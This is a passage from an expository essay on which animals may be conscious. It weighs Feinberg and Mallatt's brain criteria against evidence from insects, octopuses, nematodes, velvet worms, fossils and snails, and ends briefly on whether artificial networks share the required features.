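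Mallatt and Feinberg explain why three separate lines evolved similar brains with an idea from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who argued that only a few designs can do any given demanding job. Eyes are the best example. Fish and octopuses separately evolved spherical eyes with a single lens, and both kinds share many details that prevent the lens from blurring the image. Arthropods evolved compound eyes, which have many small lenses and a retina that curves outwards. Compound eyes give a less sharp image than single-lens eyes, but they have a wider view and detect movement better.

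Brains face a similar constraint because longer connections between neurons use more energy. In computer simulations, the arrangement that uses the least energy is a set of modules with many connections inside each one and few between them. All three groups have brains arranged this way.

This explains why good eyes and brains that use little wiring evolved more than once. But saving wiring would favour modules in any large brain, whether or not it had experiences, so the shared layout is not evidence of shared experience. Mallatt and Feinberg must also assume that experience itself has a function, which they take to be helping an animal choose between actions.

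Some biologists also doubt that all the similarities evolved independently. In 2013 Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued that the insect central complex, which helps to control movement, and the vertebrate basal ganglia, which help to select actions, evolved from the same circuit in a common ancestor. If they are right, that ancestor had some kind of brain. Consciousness could still have arisen separately in insects and vertebrates, but the two groups would not be fully independent cases for Feinberg and Mallatt's comparison.

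### From the eye to the centre of the brain

A fruit fly's compound eye has roughly 750 facets, each pointing in a slightly different direction. Signals from the retina pass through a series of processing stations in the optic lobe, on the side of the brain:

- The lamina has a repeating column of cells for each point in the visual field, and it sharpens contrast.
- The medulla keeps the columns in the same order. Its cells begin to pick out features such as colour and direction of movement.
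- The lobula and the neighbouring lobula plate respond to more complex patterns, such as a small moving object or one that is rapidly approaching.

These stations hold retinotopic maps. They also form a hierarchy, so the optic lobe meets two of Feinberg and Mallatt's requirements well.

From there, some signals reach the central complex in the middle of the brain. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, describe it as the place where an insect works out its position and movement. It receives information about polarised light in the sky, moving objects, touch and limb position.

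In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded activity in a ring-shaped part of the fly's central complex and found a single active patch that moved around the ring as the fly turned. The patch followed visible landmarks, or the fly's own movements when it was in the dark. The ring is an ordered map, because neighbouring directions activate neighbouring parts of it, but it represents only the fly's heading, which is much simpler than the mapped scene Feinberg and Mallatt have in mind.

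The mushroom bodies store memories, especially of smells. Each smell activates a small proportion of their cells, which connect to output neurons that promote either approach or avoidance. If a fly gets an electric shock while smelling something, dopamine neurons weaken the connections from the active cells to the outputs for approach, so the fly avoids that smell the next time it meets it. These dopamine and output neurons are the clearest valence circuits in the insect brain. Mallatt and Feinberg say that such circuits do not explain good and bad feelings and are only part of the mechanism behind them.

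### What the fly's wiring diagram shows

Researchers can now check some of this against a complete wiring diagram, or connectome. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presents one for a female fruit fly, reconstructed from electron microscope images. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the finished version has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections above a minimum strength. It also found that about 30 per cent of the neurons belong to a "rich club" of highly connected cells, some of which seem suited to gathering signals from many regions or sending them widely.

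This fits Feinberg and Mallatt's requirement for specialised modules with extensive links between them. But a wiring diagram shows only which neurons can influence each other, not how much two-way signalling occurs while a fly is looking at something.

The connectome also helps show what happens to the visual map when it leaves the optic lobe. In 2023 Mark Dombrovski and colleagues studied neurons that detect approaching objects. These cells receive their inputs in retinal order, but their outputs run together in the central brain, where much of that order disappears. The strength of the connections still preserves information about location. Cells that cover opposite ends of the visual field connect most strongly to different neurons, which promote take-off in different directions, so the fly jumps away from the threat.

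This is awkward for the map criterion. The fly uses the object's location to choose its escape, but the neighbour-to-neighbour layout is largely lost before the signal reaches the neurons that start the jump. Feinberg and Mallatt could count the pattern of connection strengths as a map, but their definition would then become very loose again, as it did for smell. They could also point to other pathways that keep more of the layout. But they still need evidence that detailed maps from several senses come together in the insect brain, as they do in a fish's tectum, and the central complex provides only part of that evidence.

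### Barron and Klein's midbrain argument

Andrew Barron, a biologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, reached a similar conclusion about insects by a different route. In 2016 Barron and Klein, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argued that the insect brain does what the vertebrate midbrain does, and that this is enough for experience. Their argument has four steps:

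1. In humans, the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and other structures below the cortex.
2. These structures support experience because they combine information about the surroundings, the body's movements and its needs into a single model of the animal in its environment.
3. The insect brain builds the same kind of model.
4. Insects therefore have the capacity for experience.

For the first step, Klein and Barron rely on Merker's work on the brainstem. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, such as sight, but they argue that no part of the cortex is reliably necessary for having any experience at all. Damage to the midbrain is more likely to remove consciousness altogether. Many general anaesthetics also act mainly on regions below the cortex, and activity in those regions returns as people regain consciousness.

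The second step starts from a problem every moving animal faces. When a fly turns left, the whole scene sweeps right across its eyes, and the fly has to distinguish this from real movement around it. Each sense could correct for this separately, but it is more efficient to do it once, in a model that combines the senses. The animal also has to choose between competing actions, such as feeding and fleeing, so the model has to include what its body needs.

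The table summarises the third step.

| Job | Vertebrate structure | Insect structure |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal in space | tectum | central complex |
| Learning and memory | several areas of the midbrain and basal ganglia | mushroom bodies |
| Tracking hunger, arousal and other needs | hypothalamus and nearby nuclei | clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Choosing between actions | basal ganglia | protocerebrum, which connects the other regions |

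The argument has an advantage over Feinberg and Mallatt's because it starts from people, who can report whether they are conscious. It also gives a reason why maps might matter. On this account, a map helps produce experience only as part of a model that includes the animal's own movements and needs, which could explain why some maps in the human brain produce no experience.

### Objections and replies

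Most of the published objections concern the first step. Key (2016) writes in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* that no plausible theory locates experience in the midbrain, and that Klein and Barron have therefore compared insects with a part of the human brain that works unconsciously. Key suggests looking instead for circuits that monitor the brain's own sensory processing and circuits that condense detailed sensory signals into statistical summaries.

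Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, reply that an "observer" network comes close to putting a second brain inside the first. They add that insects may pass Key's tests anyway, because neurons in the visual and smell centres produce statistical summaries, and feedback from more central regions changes how those centres respond. This is a fair answer on summaries, which are common in sensory systems, but a weaker one on self-monitoring, because feedback can change a signal without representing how the brain is processing it.

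In their 2021 paper, Key and colleagues accept that an animal might be conscious without a cortex. They use the cortex as a guide to the kinds of computation that experience requires, and find the evidence that insects perform them "underwhelming". This makes the disagreement about computation rather than anatomy, but doesn't settle which of the cortex's many computations matter.

Allen-Hermanson (2016) questions the evidence from brain damage. Some people with blindsight report a bare awareness of things in their blind field, which Merker took as a sign that structures below the cortex can produce experience. Allen-Hermanson points out that surviving patches of V1, or other visual areas of the cortex, could be responsible. Klein and Barron answer that they claim only that the lower structures provide the capacity for experience, and are neutral about whether those structures can produce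 any particular visual experience by themselves.

Allen-Hermanson also notes that one of the anaesthesia studies Klein and Barron cite found that "minimal cortical activity is necessary" for consciousness to return. Klein and Barron stress the word "minimal" and say that the activity was almost confined to one region, the anterior cingulate cortex. But if some cortical activity is always present, the study cannot show that the midbrain would be enough for consciousness without it.

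Hill (2016), in *Insects*, argues that insect behaviour is only weakly similar to the human behaviour that seems to depend on consciousness, and that the behaviour the midbrain can support is much more primitive than that human behaviour. Klein and Barron suspect that many of their critics assume experience is an advanced ability that we should credit to an animal only when simpler explanations fail. They say this assumption begs the question if experience is old and widespread. They are right that the assumption needs a defence, but rejecting it provides no positive evidence that insects have experiences.

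Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling, who compare insects with robots, question the third step because they doubt that insects need an integrated model of space to navigate. An ant, for example, can get home by keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has walked, and by comparing what it sees with remembered views. The objection also applies to Feinberg and Mallatt, who treat finding the way without a trail as a sign that an animal has a mental map.

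Merker broadly agreed with Klein and Barron, who had used his theory. Mallatt and Feinberg did too, describing themselves in their 2016 commentary as "mostly supportive". They praised the analysis of insect brains but thought parts of Merker's theory were too controversial to build on. Klein and Barron report that Mallatt and Feinberg instead offered their own account, in which consciousness shifted to the cortex later.

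This change protects the case for insects from the evidence that human experience depends on the cortex, but it also removes the argument's main advantage. If the human midbrain is no longer thought to produce experience, we can't learn from people's reports whether midbrain-like processing feels like anything. The comparison is then between insects and fish, and whether fish have experiences is also disputed.

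### How many neurons does an arthropod need?

Feinberg and Mallatt say that all arthropods are conscious, but they also suggest that consciousness requires more than about 100,000 neurons. These claims conflict because some arthropods have fewer.

| Animal | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Octopus | 500 million |
| Honeybee | 1 million |
| Ant | 250,000 |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,000 |
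| Crab or lobster | 100,000 |
| *Megaphragma*, a tiny parasitic wasp | 7,400 |
| Fruit-fly larva | 3,000 |

The bee figure comes from *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, and the figures for ants, crabs and lobsters from Feinberg and Mallatt's 2016 book. Crabs and lobsters are right at the threshold, which may have been based on them. The adult fly passes only because of its optic lobes, since about 77,500 of its neurons lie entirely within them and only about 32,000 entirely within the central brain.

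The larva of the same species falls far short. In 2023 Michael Winding and colleagues published the complete wiring diagram of its brain, with 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. They found that signals from different senses mix throughout the brain, which has many feedback loops, especially around its learning centre. The larva can also learn to approach or avoid a smell. It therefore has simple versions of several items on Feinberg and Mallatt's list, but with only about a dozen light-sensitive cells on each side of its head, it cannot see a detailed image.

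One could treat the fly like the lamprey and say it becomes conscious when it turns into an adult. That would keep the neuron figure, but it would mean some arthropods are not conscious for part of their lives.

The wasp *Megaphragma* is harder to explain away because the difficulty lies with the adult. The wasp is about a fifth of a millimetre long, smaller than some single-celled organisms. In 2012 Alexey Polilov reported that its nervous system has about 7,400 neurons as a pupa, and that nearly all of them then lose their nuclei to save space. The adult can still fly and find the insect eggs in which it lays its own. Each eye has about 29 facets, so any image it sees must be extremely coarse.

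Feinberg and Mallatt should drop the figure first, since neither of their two premises mentions it. They could then call *Megaphragma* conscious if it had converging maps and complex operant learning. But nobody has shown that it has either, and a map made from 29 points of light would be poor.

Even without the figure, the blanket claim about arthropods is too broad. As an adult, *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, lives inside crabs. It has no eyes or limbs and grows through its host as a network of root-like threads. Its ancestors may have met the criteria, but the adult clearly does not. The claim of consciousness should therefore be limited to arthropods with elaborate senses and flexible learning. That would still include bees, flies, crabs and many spiders, but leave open whether fly larvae and the smallest wasps are conscious.

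### The octopus

Octopuses have far more neurons than any insect, and they learn well. But there is less anatomical evidence that octopuses meet Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria than there is for the fly.

Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) report in *Cephalopod Behavior* that about two thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its central brain, many of them in the arms. They also identify possible counterparts of the thalamus and cortex. Signals from the body pass through a relay centre in the lower part of the brain to the frontal and vertical lobes, which combine them and store memories.

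It is less clear that the octopus brain has a map of the body. In 2009 Letizia Zullo and colleagues implanted electrodes in the higher motor centres of octopuses and stimulated them as the animals moved freely. In a mammal's motor cortex, stimulating one place moves one part of the body. Zullo and colleagues found no place where stimulation moved one arm alone. The sites that produced different movements had no orderly layout, and stronger stimulation produced more complex actions that involved more of the body.

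This result is less damaging than it seems, because the researchers were studying how the brain commands movement, and Feinberg and Mallatt's premise concerns maps of what an animal senses. An octopus could have a touch map elsewhere. A body map may also be of little use to an animal without joints, whose arms can bend anywhere and control many of their own movements. But nobody has found a touch map in the central brain, and the premise requires maps from more than one sense.

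The evidence for vision is better. In 2023 Judit Pungor, Cristopher Niell and colleagues used a dye that lights up when neurons are active to record from the octopus's optic lobe. Small light or dark spots at neighbouring positions in the visual field activated neighbouring places in the lobe, so the octopus has a retinotopic map. This is only an early stage of visual processing, however, and Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria also require the map to converge with other maps at a later stage, as the visual map does in the tectum of a fish.

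The evidence for feelings has a similar gap. Valence coding is on the list of shared features, but Mallatt and Feinberg wrote in 2021 that nobody had looked for valence circuits in cephalopods.

In 2021 Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into one arm of each octopus, and the animals later avoided a chamber they had previously preferred. When she followed the acid with a local anaesthetic, they came to prefer the chamber where they got relief. Uninjured octopuses given the anaesthetic showed no such preference. A simple reflex could not produce this result, because the animals had to remember where the pain or relief occurred and act on it later. This behaviour is good evidence for lasting negative states, though it does not settle whether the animals feel them.

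The octopus also raises the question of how many conscious subjects one animal contains. The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante argues that if the structure of consciousness follows the structure of the nervous system, an octopus may not have a unified experience. Ponte and colleagues mention the suggestion that it is more like a "community of minds". According to a review in the journal *Leonardo*, Feinberg and Mallatt's 2016 book *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* makes a good case for unity.

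A 2011 experiment supports them to some extent. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to guide one arm through a clear maze to food they could locate only by sight. The arm could not have done this by itself, so the brain must have used vision to direct it. This shows that the brain and arm can work together on a task, but not that they always do, or that the arm has no experience of its own.

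### The first cephalopods and the velvet worms

The nautilus is the obvious animal for studying when consciousness began in cephalopods, because it is the only living cephalopod outside the group formed by octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Its brain is simpler than theirs, and its eyes work like pinhole cameras, with no lens. In 2008 Robyn Crook and Jennifer Basil trained nautiluses to associate a flash of blue light with food, but Feinberg and Mallatt do not accept this kind of learning, classical conditioning, as a sign of feeling.

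If the nautilus fails the criteria, consciousness in cephalopods may have begun only after the nautilus and octopus lines split, probably more than 400 million years ago but well after the Cambrian. However, a simple nautilus would not prove that the first cephalopods were simple, because the nautilus could have lost abilities that its ancestors had. Genetic evidence suggests that it lost the lens of its eye.

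Feinberg now counts velvet worms as sentient, and some of their anatomy supports this. They have mushroom bodies, and Mallatt and Feinberg mention them alongside arthropods as animals with modular, highly connected brains. But in 2018 John Kirwan and colleagues estimated that the finest detail one species can see is between 15 and 40 degrees across, while a fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees. The eye's lens focuses the image mostly behind the retina, and the light-sensitive cells are not in an orderly array.

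The conch that can pick out objects about 1 degree wide therefore sees at least fifteen times more sharply than this velvet worm. If image-forming eyes matter, it is hard to see why the list should include the velvet worm but not the conch. Feinberg could put more weight on the velvet worm's brain than on its eyes, but he would then need to show that its other senses provide the detailed maps.

Counting velvet worms as conscious could also change when, or how many times, consciousness is thought to have evolved. If they and the arthropods inherited it from a common ancestor, it began before the first arthropods. Otherwise, it evolved independently a fourth time, in velvet worms. If it was inherited, the ancestors of water bears may have lost it, depending on where water bears fit in the family tree. These microscopic animals belong to the same larger group but have only a few hundred brain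 cells.

### Fossil brains

Arthropod fossils may be the only direct evidence of Cambrian brains. In 2012 Xiaoya Ma, Strausfeld and colleagues described dark traces in the head of a fossil from southern China, about 520 million years old. The animal, *Fuxianhuia protensa*, was an early relative of living arthropods. They interpreted the traces as a three-part brain, with optic lobes containing three successive visual centres. If they are right, the animal processed visual signals in several stages, much as insects and crabs do now.

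Other palaeontologists doubted that such soft tissue could survive, because nervous tissue usually decays quickly. A single specimen might also show an accidental stain. In 2015 Ma and colleagues answered with more specimens whose traces had matching shapes, and proposed that the tissue had become a carbon film, which pyrite later replaced in some specimens. In 2018 Jianni Liu and colleagues argued that microbes growing on the decaying animals could have produced the supposed organs.

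Because the specimens match, the stain is unlikely to be random, but microbes could have produced it by following the same body cavities in each animal. The identification of a brain is therefore plausible but not certain, and the more detailed claim of three visual centres depends on it.

Fossil eyes are less controversial than fossil brains. Trilobites from about 520 million years ago had compound eyes, and a slightly younger predator, *Anomalocaris*, had at least 16,000 lenses in each eye. Living arthropods with large compound eyes have mapped optic lobes, so these animals probably had them too. As with the early fish, this inference is based on living relatives, so it would hold even if every supposed fossil brain turned out to be a trace of microbes. Cephalopods have no comparable record from the Cambrian. Their earliest widely accepted fossils are small shells from late in the period,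 which don't preserve the eyes or brain.

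## Why nematodes are ruled out

Nematodes and arthropods belong to the same branch of animals, those that moult, but nematodes have far simpler nervous systems. Nearly all the evidence comes from one species, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Most individuals are hermaphrodites with 302 neurons, about one twenty-fifth as many as the tiny wasp *Megaphragma* has. The worm has no eyes, although some of its neurons respond to light.

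*What if worms were sentient?* (Zalucki, Brown and Key, 2023) describes how the neurons are arranged. In the adult, 180 of them surround the throat and are the closest thing the worm has to a brain. The 85 sensory neurons detect chemicals, touch, temperature, light and sound. They pass signals to 81 interneurons, which lie in three layers between the senses and the muscles. The first two layers combine signals from different senses, and the third contains "command" interneurons that start the worm crawling forwards or backwards.

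Of the connections found in every adult, about 20 per cent run back towards the senses, 45 per cent lead from the senses towards movement, and 35 per cent link neurons of the same class.

The table checks this nervous system against Feinberg and Mallatt's list.

| Feature | In *C. elegans* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many neurons | 302, against a suggested 100,000 | absent |
| Many types of neuron | 118 anatomical classes, most with only a few cells | partly present |
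| Elaborate sense organs | simple receptors, no image-forming eyes | absent |
| Reciprocal hierarchies | three layers of interneurons, with some feedback | partly present |
| Separate but connected modules | a densely linked core of interneurons, few specialised regions | partly present |
| Synchronised oscillations | some neurons switch on and off together | unknown |
| Prediction | no clear test | unknown |
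| Topographic maps | none known | absent |
| Valence coding | separate smell neurons for approach and avoidance | partly present |
| Links to movement | command interneurons | partly present |
| Selective attention and arousal | sleeping and waking states, attention unclear | partly present |
| Memory | learned smells and temperatures | partly present |

The worm clearly lacks only three of the features. It has a simple version of most of the others, and Feinberg and Mallatt do not say how much of each is enough. Its number of neuron types even looks high compared with the 95 that Lamanna and colleagues found in adult lampreys, though they sorted cells by gene activity rather than anatomy. The case against the worm therefore depends mostly on its lack of maps and on its behaviour.

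### Searching without a target

Feinberg and Mallatt describe animals with core brains as entirely reactive. A worm can follow a scent, but if it loses the trail, it can only search without a target. An animal with a mental map can head for a goal it cannot sense. For example, a rat that has learned where a platform is hidden under cloudy water will swim straight to it from a new starting point. Feinberg and Mallatt think consciousness evolved to solve this problem of getting lost. Barron and Klein, who think insects have subjective experience, exclude nematodes for much the same reason.

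In 2005 Jesse Gray, Joseph Hill and Cori Bargmann found that worms taken off a patch of bacteria at first reversed often and turned sharply, which kept them close to where they started. Over the next half hour they turned less and spread out. The early turning depended on a few identified cells, including a pair of smell neurons called AWC and a pair of interneurons called AIB. Rockefeller University's *Inside the brains of hungry worms, researchers find clues* puts this early local search at 10 to 20 minutes. *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* classifies this kind of search as a biased random walk, in which the animal changes how it moves without choosing a destination.

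Conscious animals search like this too. *A stochastic neuronal model predicts random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales* lists birds, mammals and human hunter-gatherers among those that search at random when they cannot detect food from a distance. Bargmann compares the worm to a person hunting for lost keys, first nearby and then further away. So Feinberg and Mallatt need the stronger claim that a worm *cannot* head for an absent goal. A bare plate is a poor test because it has no landmarks to steer by and no food to return to. "Entirely reactive" is also too strong, since a worm that keeps circling for 10 minutes after its last meal is responding to something that is no longer there.

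A better test came in 2021, when Eleni Gourgou and colleagues placed worms one at a time in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They moved the worms that found the food to another maze with no food or scent. Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero (2022) report in *How many neurons does it take to tell left from right?* that more than 70 per cent of these worms chose the side where the food had been, while worms trained without food split evenly. The memory lasted less than five minutes. Zalucki and colleagues take this as evidence that worms use "sensory maps", in which case Barron and Klein should count them as conscious.

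In Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero's simpler explanation, the worms veered slightly towards the rewarded side all along, rather than making a choice at the junction. They therefore tended to reach the wall of the first corridor and follow it round into the correct arm. In a computer model based on the worm's wiring, strengthening a single connection between the circuits for bending towards the back and towards the belly was enough to produce this bias.

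About half the worms flipped over between trials, and the model does not explain how they still chose correctly. A worm crawls on its side, so after a flip, a learned bend towards the belly should take it the wrong way. The worm can apparently detect which side it is lying on and correct for it. This ability goes beyond a fixed bias, but it is a sense of the body's orientation rather than a map of the maze.

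Even a sophisticated search need not involve a map. *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans* explains the worm's switch from local to wider search with a model in which the animal always moves so as to learn as much as possible about where food is. The full calculation needs a running estimate of how likely food is at each location, which would be a kind of map, but the paper also shows that a model with three neurons can approximate the strategy. Madirolas, Al-Asmar and colleagues (2023) also conclude that the worm uses a simple method, in *Caenorhabditis elegans foraging patterns follow a simple rule of thumb*. So far, Feinberg and Mallatt seem to be right that the worm has no map, though the foraging experiments they rely on are weak evidence for this.

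### Learned smells

Worms can learn to associate a smell with food or starvation. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Olfactory learning alters navigation strategies and behavioral variability in C. elegans*, tracked worms trained to associate the odour butanone with one or the other. A worm can follow a scent by changing how often it turns sharply or by curving gradually towards the source, which is called weathervaning. Training with food made worms rely more on changing how often they turned sharply, and training with starvation made them rely less on weathervaning. The researchers' model could identify a worm's training from its path alone with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

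Nematodes can form both short-term and long-term memories of butanone. According to *Nematode mind*, sensory neurons and interneurons together hold the short-term memory, while only deeper layers of the network hold the long-term one.

Some of the results have not replicated reliably, however. *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable* reports an experiment in which worms that had been starved in the presence of butanone later moved away from it, and did so again in six repeats. In seven further trials, the effect ranged from reduced to increased attraction. The researchers could not reproduce the original result by changing the agar, the worms or the experimenter.

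None of this learning meets Feinberg and Mallatt's standard, because the worm only adjusts reactions it already has. The maze learning comes closest, since the worm gets a reward for something it did. But *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* doubts that this is operant learning, because the worm would have to learn a complex sequence of actions from a single success. The paper suggests that the worm briefly holds a plan of action in working memory. That would be a more advanced ability than the turning bias, which explains most of the same results more simply.

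### Hunger and electric shock

Animals that put up with something harmful to get a reward seem to weigh good against bad, and many researchers treat such trade-offs as evidence of feeling. Nematodes also make these trade-offs. When a nematode surrounded by food meets the repellent odour octanol, it quickly backs away a short distance, then carries on. A hungry nematode takes longer to stop, then makes a long reversal and leaves in a new direction.

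Zalucki and colleagues traced this behaviour to two kinds of sensory neuron and three kinds of interneuron. When experimenters destroyed one kind of interneuron, AIB, hungry worms reacted to octanol as quickly as feeding ones. Zalucki and colleagues also calculate that the worm meets five of the eight criteria for sentience that Andrew Crump and colleagues proposed in 2022. British law recognises crabs and lobsters as sentient partly because of those criteria.

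Zalucki and colleagues argue that the circuit resembles one in the mammalian spinal cord, where sensory neurons also feed layers of interneurons with some shortcuts between them. Since an isolated spinal cord feels nothing, they conclude that trade-offs are not evidence of feeling in worms. This is a reasonable warning about the behavioural test, but the resemblance is loose, and most short pathways from senses to muscles would share it. The comparison also covers only a few of the worm's neurons.

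They also ask what is left for experience to explain once the circuit is known. Feinberg says something similar about bacteria, whose behaviour he calls "fully explained" by their molecular machinery. But neuroscientists may one day trace every step of a person's behaviour through circuits, and that would not show that the person felt nothing.

In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode* (2023), Tee, Young and colleagues put worms on a small patch of food and passed an alternating current through the plate. In one experiment, 35 worms received 30 volts for 30 seconds. Their speed rose from about 0.1 to between 0.2 and 0.3 millimetres per second, and they left the food. A shock of only 5 seconds kept them moving fast for about a minute and a half. The speed rose just as much when food covered the whole area, so a lack of food did not cause the increase.

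Something inside the worm must sustain this state after the shock ends. Mutants that could not process certain signalling molecules (neuropeptides) kept moving fast for much longer, which suggests these molecules normally help to end the state. Tee and colleagues compare the response with four proposed hallmarks of emotion. It lasts, it grows with the stimulus, it has a negative value, and it carries over to other situations, since shocked worms ignore food. They suggest it may be a form of emotion "akin to fear".

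The evidence for persistence is good, but the evidence for the other hallmarks is weaker. At 75 volts most worms slowed down until the current stopped, and after a minute at that strength they did not speed up, so the response does not simply grow with the shock. Tee and colleagues use the worms' indifference to food as evidence for both negative value and carry-over, though it could mean only that fleeing suppresses feeding. The four hallmarks come from Anderson and Adolphs, whose broad definition of valence Feinberg also uses. The experiment shows that the worms respond aversively, but it does not show that they have an unpleasant experience.

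Still, the result makes it harder to say that the worm has nothing like an emotional system. It has neurons for approach and avoidance, chemical signals that reflect hunger, and a lasting state of flight. Feinberg writes that animals at the worm's level lack the "affective infrastructure" for feelings, so he has to argue that these features are too simple. That again raises the question of how complex they would need to be.

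### From missing markers to no experience

Feinberg and Mallatt draw three conclusions in their case against nematode consciousness. These are easy to confuse, but the second and third each need a premise that the one before does not.

| Conclusion | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| The worm lacks the markers. | Its simple feedback, memory and valence coding fall below the required level. |
| The worm lacks map-like experience. | An animal can experience a scene only if its brain maps one. |
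| The worm lacks all experience. | No experience of any kind is possible without the markers. |

The first conclusion is well supported for maps and eyes. It is weaker for complex operant learning, because there it rests only on the fact that nobody has shown that worms can do it.

The second premise is plausible because things in an experienced scene lie to the left or right of one another, and something in the brain presumably has to represent that arrangement. If so, a nematode does not experience its surroundings as a scene, even if it has experiences of some other kind.

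The third premise is much stronger than the other two, which treat the markers only as sufficient for experience. Under Feinberg and Mallatt's minimal definition, experiencing a faint smell or a moment of discomfort would be enough to make the worm conscious. The worm can be ruled out only if the markers are necessary for experience. Mallatt infers that they are, but this does not follow from their being sufficient.

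Feinberg and Mallatt call their list a "minimal set" of sufficient traits, but that does not make the traits necessary for consciousness. "Minimal" means only that the set would no longer be sufficient if any trait were removed. A quite different set might still be sufficient.

Feinberg says that feelings do not need tight mapping, so on his own account a worm's lack of maps can't show that it feels no hunger or distress. The argument that it lacks these feelings has to rest on its learning and its valence circuits, where the evidence is more mixed.

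It would be largely circular for Feinberg and Mallatt to argue instead that an animal without the markers is probably not conscious because every animal known to be conscious has them. They used the markers to decide which animals are conscious. Humans are the only case that doesn't depend on the markers, and a healthy human brain has all of them, so it can't show which ones an animal could lack and still be conscious.

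Feinberg and Mallatt could also argue from function that if consciousness evolved to stop animals getting lost, an animal that gets lost presumably doesn't have it. But traits often exist before they acquire their best-known use, as feathers did before flight. Experience might have begun as simple discomfort and only later come to include a map of the animal's surroundings.

At most, the evidence supports the claim that there is no good reason to think the worm has experiences. The New York Declaration's position is roughly the same. As quoted in *Phenomenal interface theory*, it lists cephalopods, crabs and their relatives, and insects as invertebrates that may be conscious. It does not mention nematodes, but it introduces the list with "at minimum", so it does not rule them out.

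### Can experience begin suddenly?

Any theory that counts flies as conscious but not nematodes must explain how experience began somewhere in between. Irwin objects that brain anatomy, brain chemistry and behaviour all evolved gradually, so it is "not plausible" that consciousness appeared suddenly. Irwin thinks awareness gradually became more detailed as brains grew, although it may have increased faster in some lineages.

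Irwin is right that no worm ever hatched with a brain much more complex than its parents'. But small changes in a system can still have abrupt effects. If you join random pairs among 1,000 points, one link at a time, the largest connected group contains only a small fraction of the points until there are nearly 500 links. By 1,000 links, it contains about 80 per cent of them. If experience depends on many parts of the brain influencing one another, it could appear over a fairly narrow range of complexity. This is only a possibility, since nobody knows whether experience behaves like the size of a connected group.

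Irwin's view also needs a point at which consciousness begins. The 2022 editorial by Irwin and colleagues, including Mallatt, defines consciousness as something that arises from a nervous system. If awareness increases gradually with the complexity of that system, it is hard to see why the worm's 302 neurons should produce none. Irwin does not claim that nematodes are conscious, but his argument gives no reason to exclude them.

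The psychologist Arthur Reber goes further and concludes that all living cells, including bacteria, are sentient. He argues that experience cannot arise from something wholly without it, and that anyone who says it emerged in complex brains faces an "emergentist's dilemma". They have to pick a point where it began and explain what changed there, and every choice looks arbitrary.

This only moves the problem earlier. The first cells came from chemicals that were not alive, so on Reber's view experience still arose from non-experience. If that could happen once, in a cell, the general principle that it can't happen is false. Avoiding any starting point would mean attributing experience to matter itself. Mallatt admits that Tononi's integrated information theory handles this better than his own theory, because it allows some consciousness in the simplest interacting particles.

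Feinberg and Mallatt reply that experience emerged from complex brains just as life emerged from chemistry. This comparison answers the claim that nothing new can ever emerge, but it doesn't explain how experience emerged. Biologists can explain step by step how chemistry produces growth and reproduction, and nobody can yet do the same for experience.

Feinberg's definition of experience does not allow a halfway case, although his "presentient" stage looks like a compromise with gradualism. His reasons for placing animals at this stage, such as their lack of maps, suggest that they have only the precursors of experience and are non-conscious. That reading is consistent, but it does not answer Irwin's question about the next step.

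Feinberg also calls the transitions between his stages "punctuated", but says they were very broad in evolutionary terms. The last took up to 40 million years, which is fast in geological terms but long enough for millions of generations of small changes. The term describes how quickly brains became complex and doesn't show that experience switched on at a particular point.

### Snails and swimming worms

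Mallatt's borderline cases are certain land snails and the alciopid worms. They are useful here because each group, or a close relative, seems to do well on a different part of the test.

The land slug *Limax* is good at learning. Its smell centre has about 100,000 small neurons, which alone would reach Feinberg and Mallatt's suggested threshold for a brain. In 1990 Alan Gelperin and David Tank found that these neurons oscillate together and that odours change the rhythm. Earlier experiments showed that the slug can learn to avoid one smell and then use that smell to learn about another, which is one of the abilities on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list. But its eyes are small, and nobody has shown that its brain combines detailed maps from several senses.

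In 2024 Michael Bok, Anders Garm and colleagues reported high-resolution vision in *Vanadis*, an alciopid worm whose eyes weigh about twenty times as much as the rest of its head. Much less is known about what it can learn. Alciopids live in open water and are hard to keep in a laboratory, so the training experiments that Feinberg and Mallatt would need are difficult.

Suppose further work confirmed both patterns: a slug that learns well but has no converging maps, and an alciopid that has the maps but learns poorly. Under Feinberg and Mallatt's two premises, the slug would have feelings without a mapped world, and the alciopid would see a scene without having feelings about it. Both would count as conscious, since any experience is enough. But Feinberg and Mallatt required a group to pass both tests when they drew up their list of conscious animals, so neither animal would qualify for it.

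## Whether artificial networks and robots have the required features

Computers can also map what their sensors detect, and in 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt listed this as the first challenge to their theory. If mapped senses are a sign of experience, a computer with a camera would seem to have experiences. Feinberg and Mallatt replied that the theory concerns only a very specific kind of map. In a brain, the levels of the hierarchy signal to each other in both directions, and each new level adds properties that the lower ones lack. They called this organisation "quite different from that found in computers made of silicon chips and wires".

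An engineer can check whether a machine has two-way signalling. Emergent properties are less useful as a test, because artificial networks have them too. No single unit in an image-recognition network can tell a dog from a cat, but the whole network can. If Feinberg and Mallatt mean that experience itself has to emerge, nobody can apply the test without already knowing whether the machine has experience. They also accept that different physical structures can produce the same kind of mental state, so being made of silicon can't by itself rule a machine out.

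In 2019 Feinberg and Mallatt wrote that neural maps are "more multisensory, unified, and complex" than known computers and artificial intelligence can achieve. They cited a 2015 review of deep learning, and claims about the state of engineering can go out of date. They also think consciousness requires life, which would rule out every machine, but machines can still be compared with their list of brain features before that question is settled.

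### Features that do not depend on neurons

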